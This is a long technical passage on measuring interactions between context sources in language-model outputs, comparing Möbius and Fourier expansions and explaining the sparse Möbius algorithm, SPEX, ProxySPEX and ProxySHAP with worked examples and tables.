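$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)\qquad\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S)$$

### Two sources

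Let $a$ and $b$ be the mask entries of sources A and B, and let $x=1-2a$ and $y=1-2b$ be their parity variables. The table shows both expansions for the duplicated passages (OR) and the jointly necessary passages (AND).

| | Möbius | Fourier |
|---|---|---|
| OR | $a+b-ab$ | $\tfrac34-\tfrac14x-\tfrac14y-\tfrac14xy$ |
| AND | $ab$ | $\tfrac14-\tfrac14x-\tfrac14y+\tfrac14xy$ |

The two Fourier expansions differ only in the constant and the sign of the $xy$ term. A linear fit drops only the $xy$ term, so that term is the fit's entire error. Substituting $x = 1-2a$ and $y = 1-2b$ into the remaining terms gives the fitted lines from before.

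Dropping a Fourier term does not change the best-fit coefficients of the others, because the parity terms are uncorrelated over the full set of masks. For the same reason, the variance of $f$ is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. For OR, the pair term contributes a third of the variance, so the linear fit has an $R^2$ of 2/3. Möbius terms are correlated, so after one is dropped, the remaining coefficients are no longer the best fit. For example, dropping $-ab$ from the Möbius form of OR leaves $a+b$, which predicts 2 instead of 1 when both passages are present.

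For two sources, the Möbius pair coefficient is the second difference, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show in a worked example, and the Fourier pair coefficient is a quarter of it. The logits from the two-hop museum question become

$$-3.89+0.95a+0.95b+4.94ab\qquad\text{or}\qquad-1.71-1.71x-1.71y+1.24xy$$

The Möbius coefficient of 0.95 is the effect of adding one passage to an empty context. Multiplying a single-source Fourier coefficient by −2 gives the linear weight of 3.42.

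### Larger groups

For $k$ jointly necessary sources, the Möbius expansion is the single term $a_1a_2\cdots a_k$. For $k$ duplicates it has $2^k-1$ terms:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-a_i)=\sum_{T\neq\emptyset}(-1)^{|T|+1}\prod_{i\in T}a_i$$

When any one of five copies of a fact is enough (OR), the Möbius expansion has 31 nonzero coefficients, each $+1$ or $-1$. The Fourier expansion has 32 terms, both for OR and for the case where five passages are all needed (AND). Every Fourier coefficient has size 1/32 except the constant for OR.

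The Fourier coefficients of OR and AND are equal at odd orders and opposite at even orders. This is true of every value function and its dual, not only of OR and AND. Linear weights use only the coefficients of order 1, so they cannot distinguish the two. Shapley values use higher orders, but only the odd ones, as the formula in the SPEX paper by Kang and colleagues shows:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(S)}{|S|}$$

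To separate duplicates from jointly necessary passages, a score must therefore include at least some terms of even order, and pairs are the simplest.

Pairs do not capture everything, however. If an answer needs any two of three sources, its Fourier expansion is

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac14(x+y+z)+\tfrac14xyz$$

All three pair coefficients are zero, just as the averaged second differences were zero in the majority vote among three players. The triple term measures how each pair's interaction depends on whether the third source is present.

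Higher-order terms also matter when many sources repeat each other or are needed together. The parity terms are uncorrelated, so the best fit up to a given order keeps all Fourier terms up to that order and drops the rest. The next table gives the resulting $R^2$, which is the same for $k$ duplicates and for $k$ jointly necessary sources.

| Sources $k$ | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
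|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | | | |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 | | |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 | |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1 |

Adding pairs triples the $R^2$ for a group of five, but still leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

### OR terms and the choice of basis

A fact with five copies needs 31 Möbius terms only because each term is an AND, which counts when every source in its set is present. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) points out that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped. An OR term counts when at least one source in its set is present, so five duplicates need only one OR term, but five jointly necessary sources need 31.

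The Möbius and OR coefficients also use different prompts. The Möbius coefficient of a pair uses only prompts that contain no other source. In the 98-sentence Antarctica context, those prompts have at most two sentences, and the model may behave unusually with so little text. The OR coefficient of a pair uses the full context and the contexts with one or both of those sources removed. For a single source, the Möbius coefficient is the effect of adding it to an empty context, while the OR coefficient is the leave-one-out score.

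Li and Zhang proposed using AND and OR terms together. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) writes the combined expansion as

$$f(S)=f(\emptyset)+\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S}I_{\text{and}}(T)+\sum_{T\cap S\neq\emptyset}I_{\text{or}}(T)$$

An expansion that combines AND and OR terms can be much shorter than either basis alone. Suppose a response contains two facts, one that needs five passages together and another that appears in each of five other passages. If their effects on the log-probability add, two terms describe the response, compared with 32 Möbius terms or 63 Fourier terms. But the combined expansion is not unique. AND terms alone can already represent any function, so an experimenter needs a further rule, such as preferring the fewest large terms, to decide how to divide an effect between AND and OR terms.

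An expansion is sparse if only a few coefficients are far from zero, and it has low order if those coefficients belong to small sets. Sparsity depends on the basis, because the same function of $k$ sources can have different numbers of nonzero terms in different bases.

| Pattern | AND terms (Möbius) | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $k$ | $k$ | $k+1$ |
| Jointly necessary | $1$ | $2^k-1$ | $2^k$ |
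| Duplicates | $2^k-1$ | $1$ | $2^k$ |
| Parity | $2^k$ | $2^k$ | $1$ |

Parity can arise in ordinary language because two negations can cancel. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The sentence scored +0.98, but masking "never" changed the score to −0.96. The Möbius coefficients of "never" and "fails" were both strongly negative, while the coefficient for the pair was strongly positive.

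The same paper tested sparsity on three small models for which the full transform was feasible. One diagnosed breast cancer from 20 measurements, one classified the sentiment of reviews with 17 to 19 words, and one answered multiple-choice questions about passages of 15 sentences. For each model, at most a few thousand Möbius coefficients brought $R^2$ close to 1, and low-order coefficients were nearly always enough. A few thousand is a tiny share of the million or so coefficients for 20 inputs, but a sizable share of the 32,768 for 15 sentences. These counts may be higher than necessary, because the experiment added coefficients in order of set size instead of searching for the best ones.

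### How noise affects the two expansions

A Möbius coefficient of order $t$ is a sum of $2^t$ measured values with alternating signs. Suppose each measurement has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. Changing a sign does not change a variance, so the errors accumulate, as *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) derives:

$$\mathrm{Var}[m(T)]=2^t\sigma^2$$

A Fourier coefficient of any order is a signed average of the values at all $2^d$ masks, so independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each value gives it a variance of $\sigma^2/2^d$. If the coefficient is instead estimated from $n$ random masks, the noise contributes $\sigma^2/n$ to its variance, again regardless of order.

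The Fourier coefficients of an AND are smaller too, so looking only at the size of the error is misleading. The next table compares each coefficient of an AND with its standard error, for $\sigma=0.1$ and 1,024 masks in the Fourier case.

| Order $t$ | Möbius coefficient | Error | Fourier coefficient (size) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
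| 8 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.0039 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.0010 | 0.003 |

The Fourier coefficient is larger relative to its error up to order 8, but at order 10 the ratio is the same in both bases because the Möbius coefficient then also uses 1,024 masks. The Fourier basis has its advantage because every mask contributes to every coefficient, while the Möbius formula uses only the subsets of one particular set. High-order interactions remain hard to detect in either basis. The table leaves out the error that a random sample adds from the other Fourier coefficients.

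In context attribution, "noise" mostly means small real effects that a sparse surrogate treats as zero, such as the effect of a sentence reading slightly oddly after a deletion. It is rarely random measurement error, because the probability of a fixed answer is nearly the same each time the same prompt is run. Similar masks probably share some of these effects, which would then partly cancel in an alternating sum. The factor of $2^t$ assumes independent errors, so it may overstate the problem.

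*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* warns that a small error in a network's output can change the extracted interactions considerably, especially at high orders. The paper removed noise from the outputs before counting the important interactions, so its counts partly depend on that step.

### The 2024 sparse Möbius algorithm

The Möbius formula needs only a few masks for a small set, but with hundreds of sources there are far too many sets to test. In 2024, Kang and colleagues developed a three-step algorithm that finds the nonzero coefficients without testing each set.

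The algorithm sorts interactions into bins. It divides some of the sources into $b$ groups and removes or keeps each group as a whole, with all other sources present, which gives $2^b$ masks. Interactions share a bin if they have members in exactly the same groups. With two groups, for example, the four bins hold the interactions that involve neither group, only group 1, only group 2, or both. A small Möbius transform of the values measured under these masks gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin.

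To find which sources an interaction includes, the algorithm repeats the measurements with some extra sources removed. An interaction disappears if any of its sources is removed. If a bin contains only one interaction, its total either stays the same or falls to zero, and the algorithm identifies the interaction's sources from the removals that bring the total to zero. If the total changes to any other value, the bin contains several interactions.

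The algorithm uses three different groupings, so two interactions that share a bin in one grouping may be in separate bins in another. After identifying an interaction, the algorithm subtracts its coefficient from the other bins that contain it. This can leave a single interaction in a bin that previously held two. The algorithm repeats this process, called peeling, until it can find no more interactions.

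Removing the extra sources one at a time takes one repetition per source. Group testing reduces this number. The method goes back to Robert Dorfman, who proposed pooling blood samples when testing soldiers for syphilis, because a negative pool clears everyone in it at once. Here, a pool is a set of sources removed together, and the result is positive if it includes a member of the interaction. If no interaction has more than $t$ members, about $t\log d$ pools are enough. For $K$ nonzero coefficients and $d$ sources, the total number of masks is

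$$O(Kt\log d)$$

compared with $O(Kd)$ for interactions of any order. The experimenter can choose all the masks in advance and run them in parallel. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 interactions of any order, the algorithm recovered every coefficient from $10^{-294}$ percent of the possible masks, which is still roughly 100,000.

The bound depends on strong assumptions:

- Exactly $K$ coefficients are nonzero, and their sets are a random selection from all sets of up to $t$ sources.
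- The maximum order $t$ grows no faster than about $d^{0.41}$, and the guarantee is asymptotic, with a failure probability of order $1/K$.
- In the version with noise, all nonzero coefficients have the same size, although the paper says that a minimum size is enough in practice.

Duplicated passages violate the first assumption. Five copies of a fact produce 31 coefficients on the same five sources, so these interactions would tend to share bins more often than randomly chosen ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions overlap, since words with a strong pair effect often appear together in important triples. They suggest that a more specialized algorithm could exploit this overlap.

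The theorem also assumes a favourable noise model, which adds independent errors of equal size to the bin totals after the Möbius transform. If the errors were in the model's outputs instead, the transform would amplify them. With eight groups, the standard error of a bin total would range from $\sigma$ to $16\sigma$, depending on how many groups the bin involves, and the errors in different bins would be correlated. The theorem therefore does not cover the amplification that makes Möbius coefficients hard to estimate.

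On the real models, the algorithm's surrogates were up to twice as faithful as Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms. They were clearly more faithful on the breast cancer and sentiment tasks, but differed little from a Faith-Banzhaf surrogate on the multiple-choice questions, the task closest to context attribution. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because a single sentence usually contained the whole answer, which would leave few interactions to find.

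A year later, Kang and colleagues, much the same group, judged that the algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise, so they used the Fourier basis in SPEX. Their experiments do not include the 2024 algorithm as a baseline, so they do not show how badly it fails on language models. The group did find that LASSO on Fourier terms up to a fixed order was typically more faithful than Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shap, which use AND terms. Without a penalty, least squares on the same masks would give the same predictions in both bases, because AND terms and parity terms up to the same order can represent the same functions. A LASSO penalty breaks this equivalence because it favours functions that are sparse in the chosen basis.

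### Interaction indices

Interaction indices give a score to every set of up to $r$ sources. Unlike a Möbius expansion cut off at order $r$, they account in some way for the terms above the limit. Three are common in this literature:

- **Faith-Banzhaf** is the least-squares fit of AND terms up to order $r$, with all masks weighted equally. At $r=1$, its scores are the linear weights.
- **Faith-Shap** is the corresponding fit with the mask weights that produce Shapley values at $r=1$.
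- **Shapley-Taylor** keeps the exact Möbius coefficients below order $r$ and divides each higher-order coefficient equally among its subsets of size $r$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor share some axioms. Shapley-Taylor adds a rule for distributing higher-order interactions, while Faith-Shap requires the best fit to $f$.

The next table gives the three indices with $r=2$ for three duplicates and for three jointly necessary sources. It also gives the Banzhaf interaction, the second difference averaged over all sets of the other sources.

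| Index | Duplicates: each source | Duplicates: each pair | Jointly necessary: each source | Jointly necessary: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Banzhaf | 3/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 5/6 | −1/2 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | −2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value and interaction | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The pair scores have opposite signs in the two cases under every index, so every index distinguishes the cases. Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap also give each jointly necessary source a negative single-source score. These negative scores only offset the pair terms. They don't mean that the sources are harmful, since adding such a source never lowers $f$.

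Computing these indices directly requires a coefficient for every set up to order $r$, or about $d^r$ coefficients. The Antarctica context has 4,753 pairs of sentences, 152,096 triples and about 68 million sets of five. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, add that so many scores are hard to interpret. They also note that a score for an unordered pair doesn't show how each source affects the other's attribution.

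### Converting Fourier coefficients

All these scores can be calculated from the coefficients of a sparse Fourier surrogate, so enumeration is unnecessary. The next table gives the conversion formulas from the appendices of the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers, where $t$ and $s$ are the sizes of $T$ and $S$. The last two columns check each formula on two sources, using source A for the first two rows and the pair for the others.

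| Score | From Fourier coefficients | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weight (Banzhaf value) | $-2F(\{i\})$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | $-2\sum_{S\ni i,\ s\text{ odd}}F(S)/s$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Möbius coefficient $m(T)$ | $(-2)^t\sum_{S\supseteq T}F(S)$ | −1 | 1 |
| OR coefficient | $-(-2)^t\sum_{S\supseteq T}(-1)^sF(S)$ | 1 | −1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | $(-2)^tF(T)$ | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | $(-2)^t\sum_{S\supseteq T,\ s-t\text{ even}}F(S)/(s-t+1)$ | −1 | 1 |
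| Faith-Banzhaf | $(-2)^t\sum_{S\supseteq T,\ s\le r}F(S)$ | −1 | 1 |

The other two indices are easier to write in terms of Möbius coefficients, which the table supplies. Shapley-Taylor equals $m(T)$ when $t<r$, and at the top order it is

$$\sum_{S\supseteq T}\binom{s}{r}^{-1}m(S)$$

Faith-Shap is

$$m(T)+(-1)^{r-t}\,\frac{t}{r+t}\binom{r}{t}\sum_{S\supset T,\ s>r}\frac{\binom{s-1}{r}}{\binom{s+r-1}{r+t}}\,m(S)$$

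Some of the noise problem remains after conversion because the factor $(-2)^t$ multiplies any error in the Fourier coefficients. For an AND coefficient of order 5, the error is 32 times the combined error of the terms in its sum. A surrogate with few terms limits how many errors enter that sum, but if it omits a real term, the conversion multiplies the resulting error by the same factor.

The signs also depend on whether $S$ denotes the sources kept or the sources masked, and the SPEX paper uses $S$ inconsistently. Switching between the two reverses the sign of every odd-order Fourier coefficient but leaves the pairwise coefficients unchanged. It also swaps the roles of AND and OR terms, so an experimenter should test the convention on one known case before converting.

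The conversion table in the ProxySPEX paper by Butler and colleagues gives the Banzhaf interaction as $-2F(T)$ for a set of any size, which is correct for a single source but should be $4F(T)$ for a pair. With two duplicates, $F$ is −1/4 for the pair, so the correct interaction is −1, which matches the second difference. The printed formula gives +1/2, and the wrong sign would make duplicates look jointly necessary. The error probably arose in copying, because Butler and colleagues credit the conversion to the appendix of the SPEX paper, which derives $(-2)^tF(T)$ for a set of size $t$.

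## How can the important interactions be found without testing every combination?

A context of ten passages has 1,024 masks and 45 pairs, so an experimenter can run every mask and calculate every coefficient exactly. With 100 sentences, there are about $10^{30}$ masks, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

Between these sizes, listing the interactions still works if their order (the number of sources in each interaction) is low. For 30 passages, a surrogate with an intercept and a term for every source and every pair has only 466 coefficients, which an ordinary regression can estimate from about a thousand masks. Kang and colleagues note in the SPEX paper that this is feasible when both the number of sources and the order are small. But for 100 sentences, a surrogate that also includes triples has 166,751 coefficients.

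The two main methods for long contexts avoid listing the candidate interactions. SPEX uses masks designed to show which sources a large coefficient involves. ProxySPEX uses random masks and finds the interactions with decision trees.

### How SPEX sorts interactions into bins

SPEX estimates Fourier coefficients. Like the 2024 Möbius algorithm, it sorts the interactions into bins and looks for bins that contain only one large coefficient.

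The program first draws $b$ random groups of sources, tossing a fair coin for each source in each group. It then makes one mask for each of the $2^b$ ways of choosing some of the groups. A mask keeps the sources that belong to an odd number of the chosen groups and removes the rest. A small Fourier transform of the $2^b$ measured values gives the total of the coefficients in each bin:

$$U(j)=\sum_{T\text{ in bin }j}F(T)$$

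The bin of a set $T$ depends on whether $T$ has an odd or even number of members in each group. Under each of these masks, all the sets in a bin have the same sign, so the measurements give only the sum of their coefficients, an effect known as aliasing.

A small case shows the steps. Suppose the context has ten passages, A to J. The recorded value rises by 1 if A and B are both present, as in the museum question, and by 0.2 if C is present. The other seven passages have no effect. There are then five nonzero Fourier coefficients, which the experimenter does not know:

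| Set | None (the constant) | A | B | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

Let group 1 be A, C, D, F and H, and group 2 be B, C, F, G and J. These two groups give four masks.

| Groups chosen | Passages kept | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 0 |
| Group 1 | A, C, D, F, H | 0.2 |
| Group 2 | B, C, F, G, J | 0.2 |
| Both | A, B, D, G, H, J | 1 |

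The last mask removes C and F because they belong to both groups. To get a bin's total, the program adds or subtracts the four values and divides by 4. For sets with an odd number of members in group 1 and an even number in group 2, it subtracts the values for the masks that used group 1:

$$\frac{0-0.2+0.2-1}{4}=-0.25$$

This is the coefficient of A, but the total alone does not say so. With ten passages, 256 different sets belong to this bin.

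### How shifted masks identify an interaction

To find out which set produced the total, SPEX repeats the measurements with shifted masks. A shifted mask removes some chosen sources wherever the original mask kept them and keeps them wherever it removed them. This changes the sign of $F(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of the shifted sources, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

The simplest version shifts one passage at a time. The table shows each bin's total before and after a shift.

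| Bin: odd number of members in | No shift | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C | Shift any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Group 1 only | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Group 2 only | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both groups | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The total for "group 1 only" changes sign only when A shifts, so it is the coefficient for A. By the same reasoning, the next total is the coefficient for B, and the first is the constant. The last total also changes in size, which a single coefficient cannot do. Its bin contains two coefficients, one for the pair A and B and one for C.

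A second grouping can separate them. Group 1 is now A, C, E, G and I, and group 2 is B, D, E, H and I. The pair A and B is alone in its bin, and the bin's total of 0.25 changes sign when either passage shifts. C now shares a bin with A, and their total is −0.35. A's coefficient of −0.25 is already known from the first grouping, so the program can subtract it from this total. The remaining −0.10 changes sign only when C shifts, so it is C's coefficient.

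That recovers all five coefficients from at most 88 of the 1,024 masks (two groupings of four masks each, in eleven versions). The pair's coefficient is positive, so A and B are needed together rather than duplicates.

SPEX repeats this subtraction over all its groupings, like the peeling in the 2024 algorithm. Kang and colleagues call this process message passing, because the program sends each new coefficient to every bin that contains it.

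Five passages that duplicate each other or are needed together have 32 Fourier coefficients. In any one grouping, either all 32 fall into different bins or each shares its bin with at least one other. With eight random groups, the chance that all 32 are separate is 88%. SPEX uses three independent groupings, so the chance that none of them separates the coefficients is only about 0.2%, although coefficients from other interactions can still fall into the same bins.

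### How an error-correcting code reduces the number of shifts

Shifting one source at a time would take 100 shifts for 100 sentences, but far fewer are enough if each shift covers many sources and the pattern of sign changes still identifies the interaction.

If every interaction contained only one source, three shifts would be enough to tell seven sources apart. The sources would be numbered 1 to 7 in binary, and each shift would reverse those with a 1 in a particular digit position. Source 5 is 101 in binary, so its coefficient would change sign in the first and third shifts. But the coefficient for the pair of sources 3 (011) and 5 (101) would change sign in the first and second shifts, just as the coefficient for source 6 (110) would. Telling sets of several sources apart therefore takes more shifts.

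SPEX takes its shifts from a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. The sender adds check digits to a message, and the receiver uses them to correct a limited number of wrong digits. In SPEX, the message would be a row of digits with a 1 for each source in the interaction and a 0 for every other source. Each check digit indicates whether the interaction contains an odd number of sources from a particular list. The experimenter can find that digit by shifting exactly the sources on the list and checking whether the sign changes.

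The experimenter therefore has the check digits but not the message. SPEX uses all zeros as the message and runs the usual decoder, which treats each missing 1 as an error and corrects it. This works because interactions involve few sources. The message for a pair is missing only two 1s, even with 1,000 sources.

The decoder can correct up to $t$ errors, including any check digits that the experimenter misread, so it is certain to succeed if

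$$|T|+\text{number of misread signs}\le t$$

Kang and colleagues set $t=5$ because most of the interactions they found involved fewer than five sources. At that setting, the decoder can tolerate three misread signs when finding a pair, but none when finding an interaction among five sources.

Signs can be misread because a real bin also contains many small coefficients. If the large one is 0.25 and the small ones add up to −0.30 under some shift, the total is −0.05 and the sign is wrong. Signs are least certain when the total is this close to zero, so SPEX also tries reversing those signs. It then checks that the decoded set belongs to the bin where it was found, which a random wrong set would do only once in 256 tries. To estimate the coefficient, SPEX undoes the sign changes and averages the totals over all the shifts, which reduces the influence of the small coefficients.

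With $C$ groupings, $2^b$ masks in each and about $t\log_2 d$ shifts, the number of masks is roughly

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\log_2 d$$

Kang and colleagues used $C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$, which gives about 25,500 masks for 100 sources. The actual number is $3\times256\times41=31{,}488$, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and a code for 100 sources has 40 shifts plus the unshifted version. The same calculation gives 43,008 masks for 1,000 sources, so the length of the context has little effect on the number of masks, but even a short context needs tens of thousands.

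An experimenter can choose all these masks in advance and run them in parallel. But the masks have to follow the design, so SPEX can't reuse random masks from an earlier ContextCite run. It also lacks a recovery theorem like the 2024 Möbius algorithm's, because Kang and colleagues left the theoretical analysis for later work.

### Is the sparsity assumption reasonable?

SPEX can fail if too many coefficients are large, because few bins then contain only one large coefficient. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which AND and OR interactions are sparse. One condition is that the model has no interactions above some maximum order, and another is that its average output falls steadily as an experimenter masks more of the input. A context with a passage that withdraws an earlier claim could violate the second condition, because removing that passage makes the answer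 more likely.

The same paper extracted interactions from several open-weight language models and found that only a few were strong. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for 20 input samples. Both papers divide each interaction's strength by the largest for that model and dataset, so one very strong interaction can make all the others look negligible.

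These results also concern AND and OR terms, whereas SPEX requires sparse Fourier coefficients. An AND with five sources has 32 Fourier terms, which SPEX can handle, but an AND with ten sources has 1,024, four times the number of bins in each grouping. The sparsity assumption is therefore more plausible when a fact has two or three copies than when a long report repeats it on every page.

### How ProxySPEX works

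ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues published later in 2025, replaces the designed masks with a simpler procedure:

1. Draw masks uniformly at random, as ContextCite does, and record the value function for each.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees that predict the value from the mask.
3. Calculate the exact Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest.
4. Refit the kept coefficients to the original measurements by regression, if cross-validation shows that this reduces the error.

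A decision tree predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular source is present. The answer to one question determines the next, and each path ends in a leaf with a predicted value. Gradient boosting fits many trees in sequence, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions.

The trees stand in for the language model, which makes the third step cheap. Calculating the language model's own coefficients would take $2^d$ passes, but a tree's coefficients follow directly from its structure. Suppose a tree first asks about source $i$. Let $L$ be the coefficients of the branch for masks without $i$, and $R$ those of the branch for masks with it. For every set $S$ that does not contain $i$,

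$$F(S)=\frac{L(S)+R(S)}{2}\qquad\qquad F(S\cup\{i\})=\frac{L(S)-R(S)}{2}$$

The program starts at the leaves and applies this rule at each question up to the top. For two jointly necessary passages, the tree asks whether A is present. If not, it predicts 0. If so, it asks about B and predicts 1 if B is present and 0 otherwise. The question about B has a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for B. Combining that branch with the 0 for masks without A gives

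| Set | $L$ (A absent) | $R$ (A present) | Coefficient without A | Coefficient with A added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| B | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

These are the four coefficients of AND. For duplicates, the tree checks for B only when A is absent, and the same rule gives the coefficients of OR.

Since the Fourier transform is linear, the program can add up the coefficients of all the trees. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients predicted as well as the full set on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. The depth of the trees limits how many sources an interaction can include, since a tree with at most three questions on any path can only contain interactions of up to three sources. Butler and colleagues tried limits of three and five questions, as well as no limit.

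Uniform masks also let an experimenter reuse existing measurements. To study training data, Butler and colleagues fitted ProxySPEX to 300,000 stored results from the *Datamodels* experiments, which used random halves of the training data. A ContextCite user could likewise fit trees to existing masks, though the usual 32 would be far too few.

### The hierarchy assumption

ProxySPEX assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a set of sources has a large Fourier coefficient, smaller sets within it usually do too. Butler and colleagues measure this by the direct subset rate (DSR). Let $\mathcal F_K$ be the sets with the $K$ largest coefficients. For each set, the program removes one source at a time and records how often the smaller set is also in $\mathcal F_K$. The DSR is the average over all $K$ sets:

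$$\mathrm{DSR}=\frac1K\sum_{T\in\mathcal F_K}\frac1{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf 1\{T\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_K\}$$

The constant has no sources to remove, so it counts as 1. In the paper's example, the four largest coefficients belong to the constant, source 1, source 2 and the pair of sources 1 and 3. The first three score 1. The pair scores 1/2 because source 1 is among the four and source 3 is not. The DSR is the average of the four scores, 7/8.

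To measure the DSR on real models, Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until the surrogate's $R^2$ exceeded 0.9. The DSR was consistently above 80%. SPEX does not assume a hierarchy, so the result isn't circular.

A DSR of 80% is weaker evidence than it seems, because each individual source scores 1 as long as the constant is on the list. For example, if an answer needs any two of three sources, the nonzero coefficients are the constant, the three individual sources and the triple. The DSR is exactly 80%, even though the triple is the only interaction and none of its pairs are on the list.

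The staircase rate, a second measure in the paper's appendix, is more convincing. It is the share of sets that one can build from the empty set by adding one source at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. It was nearly 100% on both tasks. The strictest measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, was lower and fell somewhat as the list grew. Neither task involved retrieved passages, so the evidence for context attribution is indirect.

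### Why duplicated and jointly needed passages suit decision trees

With $k$ duplicates or $k$ jointly necessary sources, every subset has a nonzero coefficient, so a list that includes all these subsets has a DSR of 1. A parity function of two or more sources has only one nonzero coefficient, so its DSR is 0.

This matters because a tree is built greedily, with each split being the one that most reduces the prediction error at that point. Under uniform masks, splitting on source $i$ first reduces the variance by $F(\{i\})^2$. Splitting first on a source whose own coefficient is zero therefore gives no reduction, however important its interactions are.

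The next table shows the share of the remaining variance that the best question removes when five sources matter. The figures for jointly necessary sources are for the branch where every source asked about so far is present, and the figures for duplicates are for the branch where every source asked about so far is absent. The figures for parity assume that the tree's questions happen to be about the right sources.

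| Pattern | 1st question | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates or jointly necessary | 1/31 | 1/15 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When sources are duplicates or jointly necessary, each answer makes the next question easier for a greedy tree to find. With parity, the first four questions bring no improvement, so the tree has no basis for choosing them over questions about irrelevant sources.

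Two cancelling negations, as in "never fails", are close to a parity pattern, but their effects rarely balance exactly, so each word usually has some effect of its own that a tree can use.

Butler and colleagues tested the limits of the assumption with artificial functions. One had coefficients for ten random sets of five inputs and for all of their subsets. Boosted trees predicted it much better than LASSO, random forests or neural networks. Random forests also use decision trees, but they average trees that were fitted separately, which makes them less effective when the output is a sum of several unrelated effects, as it may well be for a long response containing several facts. Boosted trees did poorly on another function, which had coefficients for ten such sets but not for any of their subsets.

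Fitting trees still requires decisive masks. Butler and colleagues used between $2d\log_2 d$ and $8d\log_2 d$ masks, or about 1,330 to 5,320 for 100 sources. Of 1,330 masks, about 42 would be decisive for a group of five sources, but only about one for a group of ten.

### ProxySHAP

A newer method keeps the trees but skips the Fourier coefficients. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced ProxySHAP, which calculates interaction scores directly from the leaves. Consider a leaf with value $c$ whose path asks about $q$ sources. If these include all $s$ sources in a set $S$, the leaf adds

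$$(-1)^u\,\frac{c}{2^{\,q-s}}$$

to the Banzhaf interaction of $S$, where $u$ is the number of sources in $S$ that must be absent to reach the leaf. If the path does not ask about every source in $S$, the leaf adds nothing.

The tree for jointly necessary passages has one leaf with a value of 1, which requires both A and B to be present. Here $u=0$, so the interaction is +1. The tree for duplicates has two leaves with a value of 1. The path to one tests only A, so it adds nothing to the interaction. The path to the other requires A to be absent and B to be present, so $u=1$ and the interaction is −1.

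The calculation is usually much faster than using the Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as $4^h$ for a tree of depth $h$, or about a million per tree at depth ten. ProxySPEX has to discard most of them before the optional refit, and Thies and colleagues describe a version that keeps just enough to account for 95% of the sum of squared coefficients. As they raised this cut-off, ProxySPEX's scores came closer to ProxySHAP's. Discarding small coefficients affects Möbius coefficients and Shapley interactions more than Banzhaf interactions, which use only one Fourier coefficient each.

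ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' errors by using the same masks to estimate the interactions in the part of the value function that the trees failed to predict, then adding these to the trees' interactions. The corrected scores are exact if the experimenter measures every mask. With fewer masks, the correction adds noise, and the bound on its variance for Shapley interactions of order $k$ grows as $d^{k-1}$ divided by the number of masks. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 sources. For triples among 100 sentences, keeping the bound small would take far more than 10,000 masks, so the uncorrected version is more practical.

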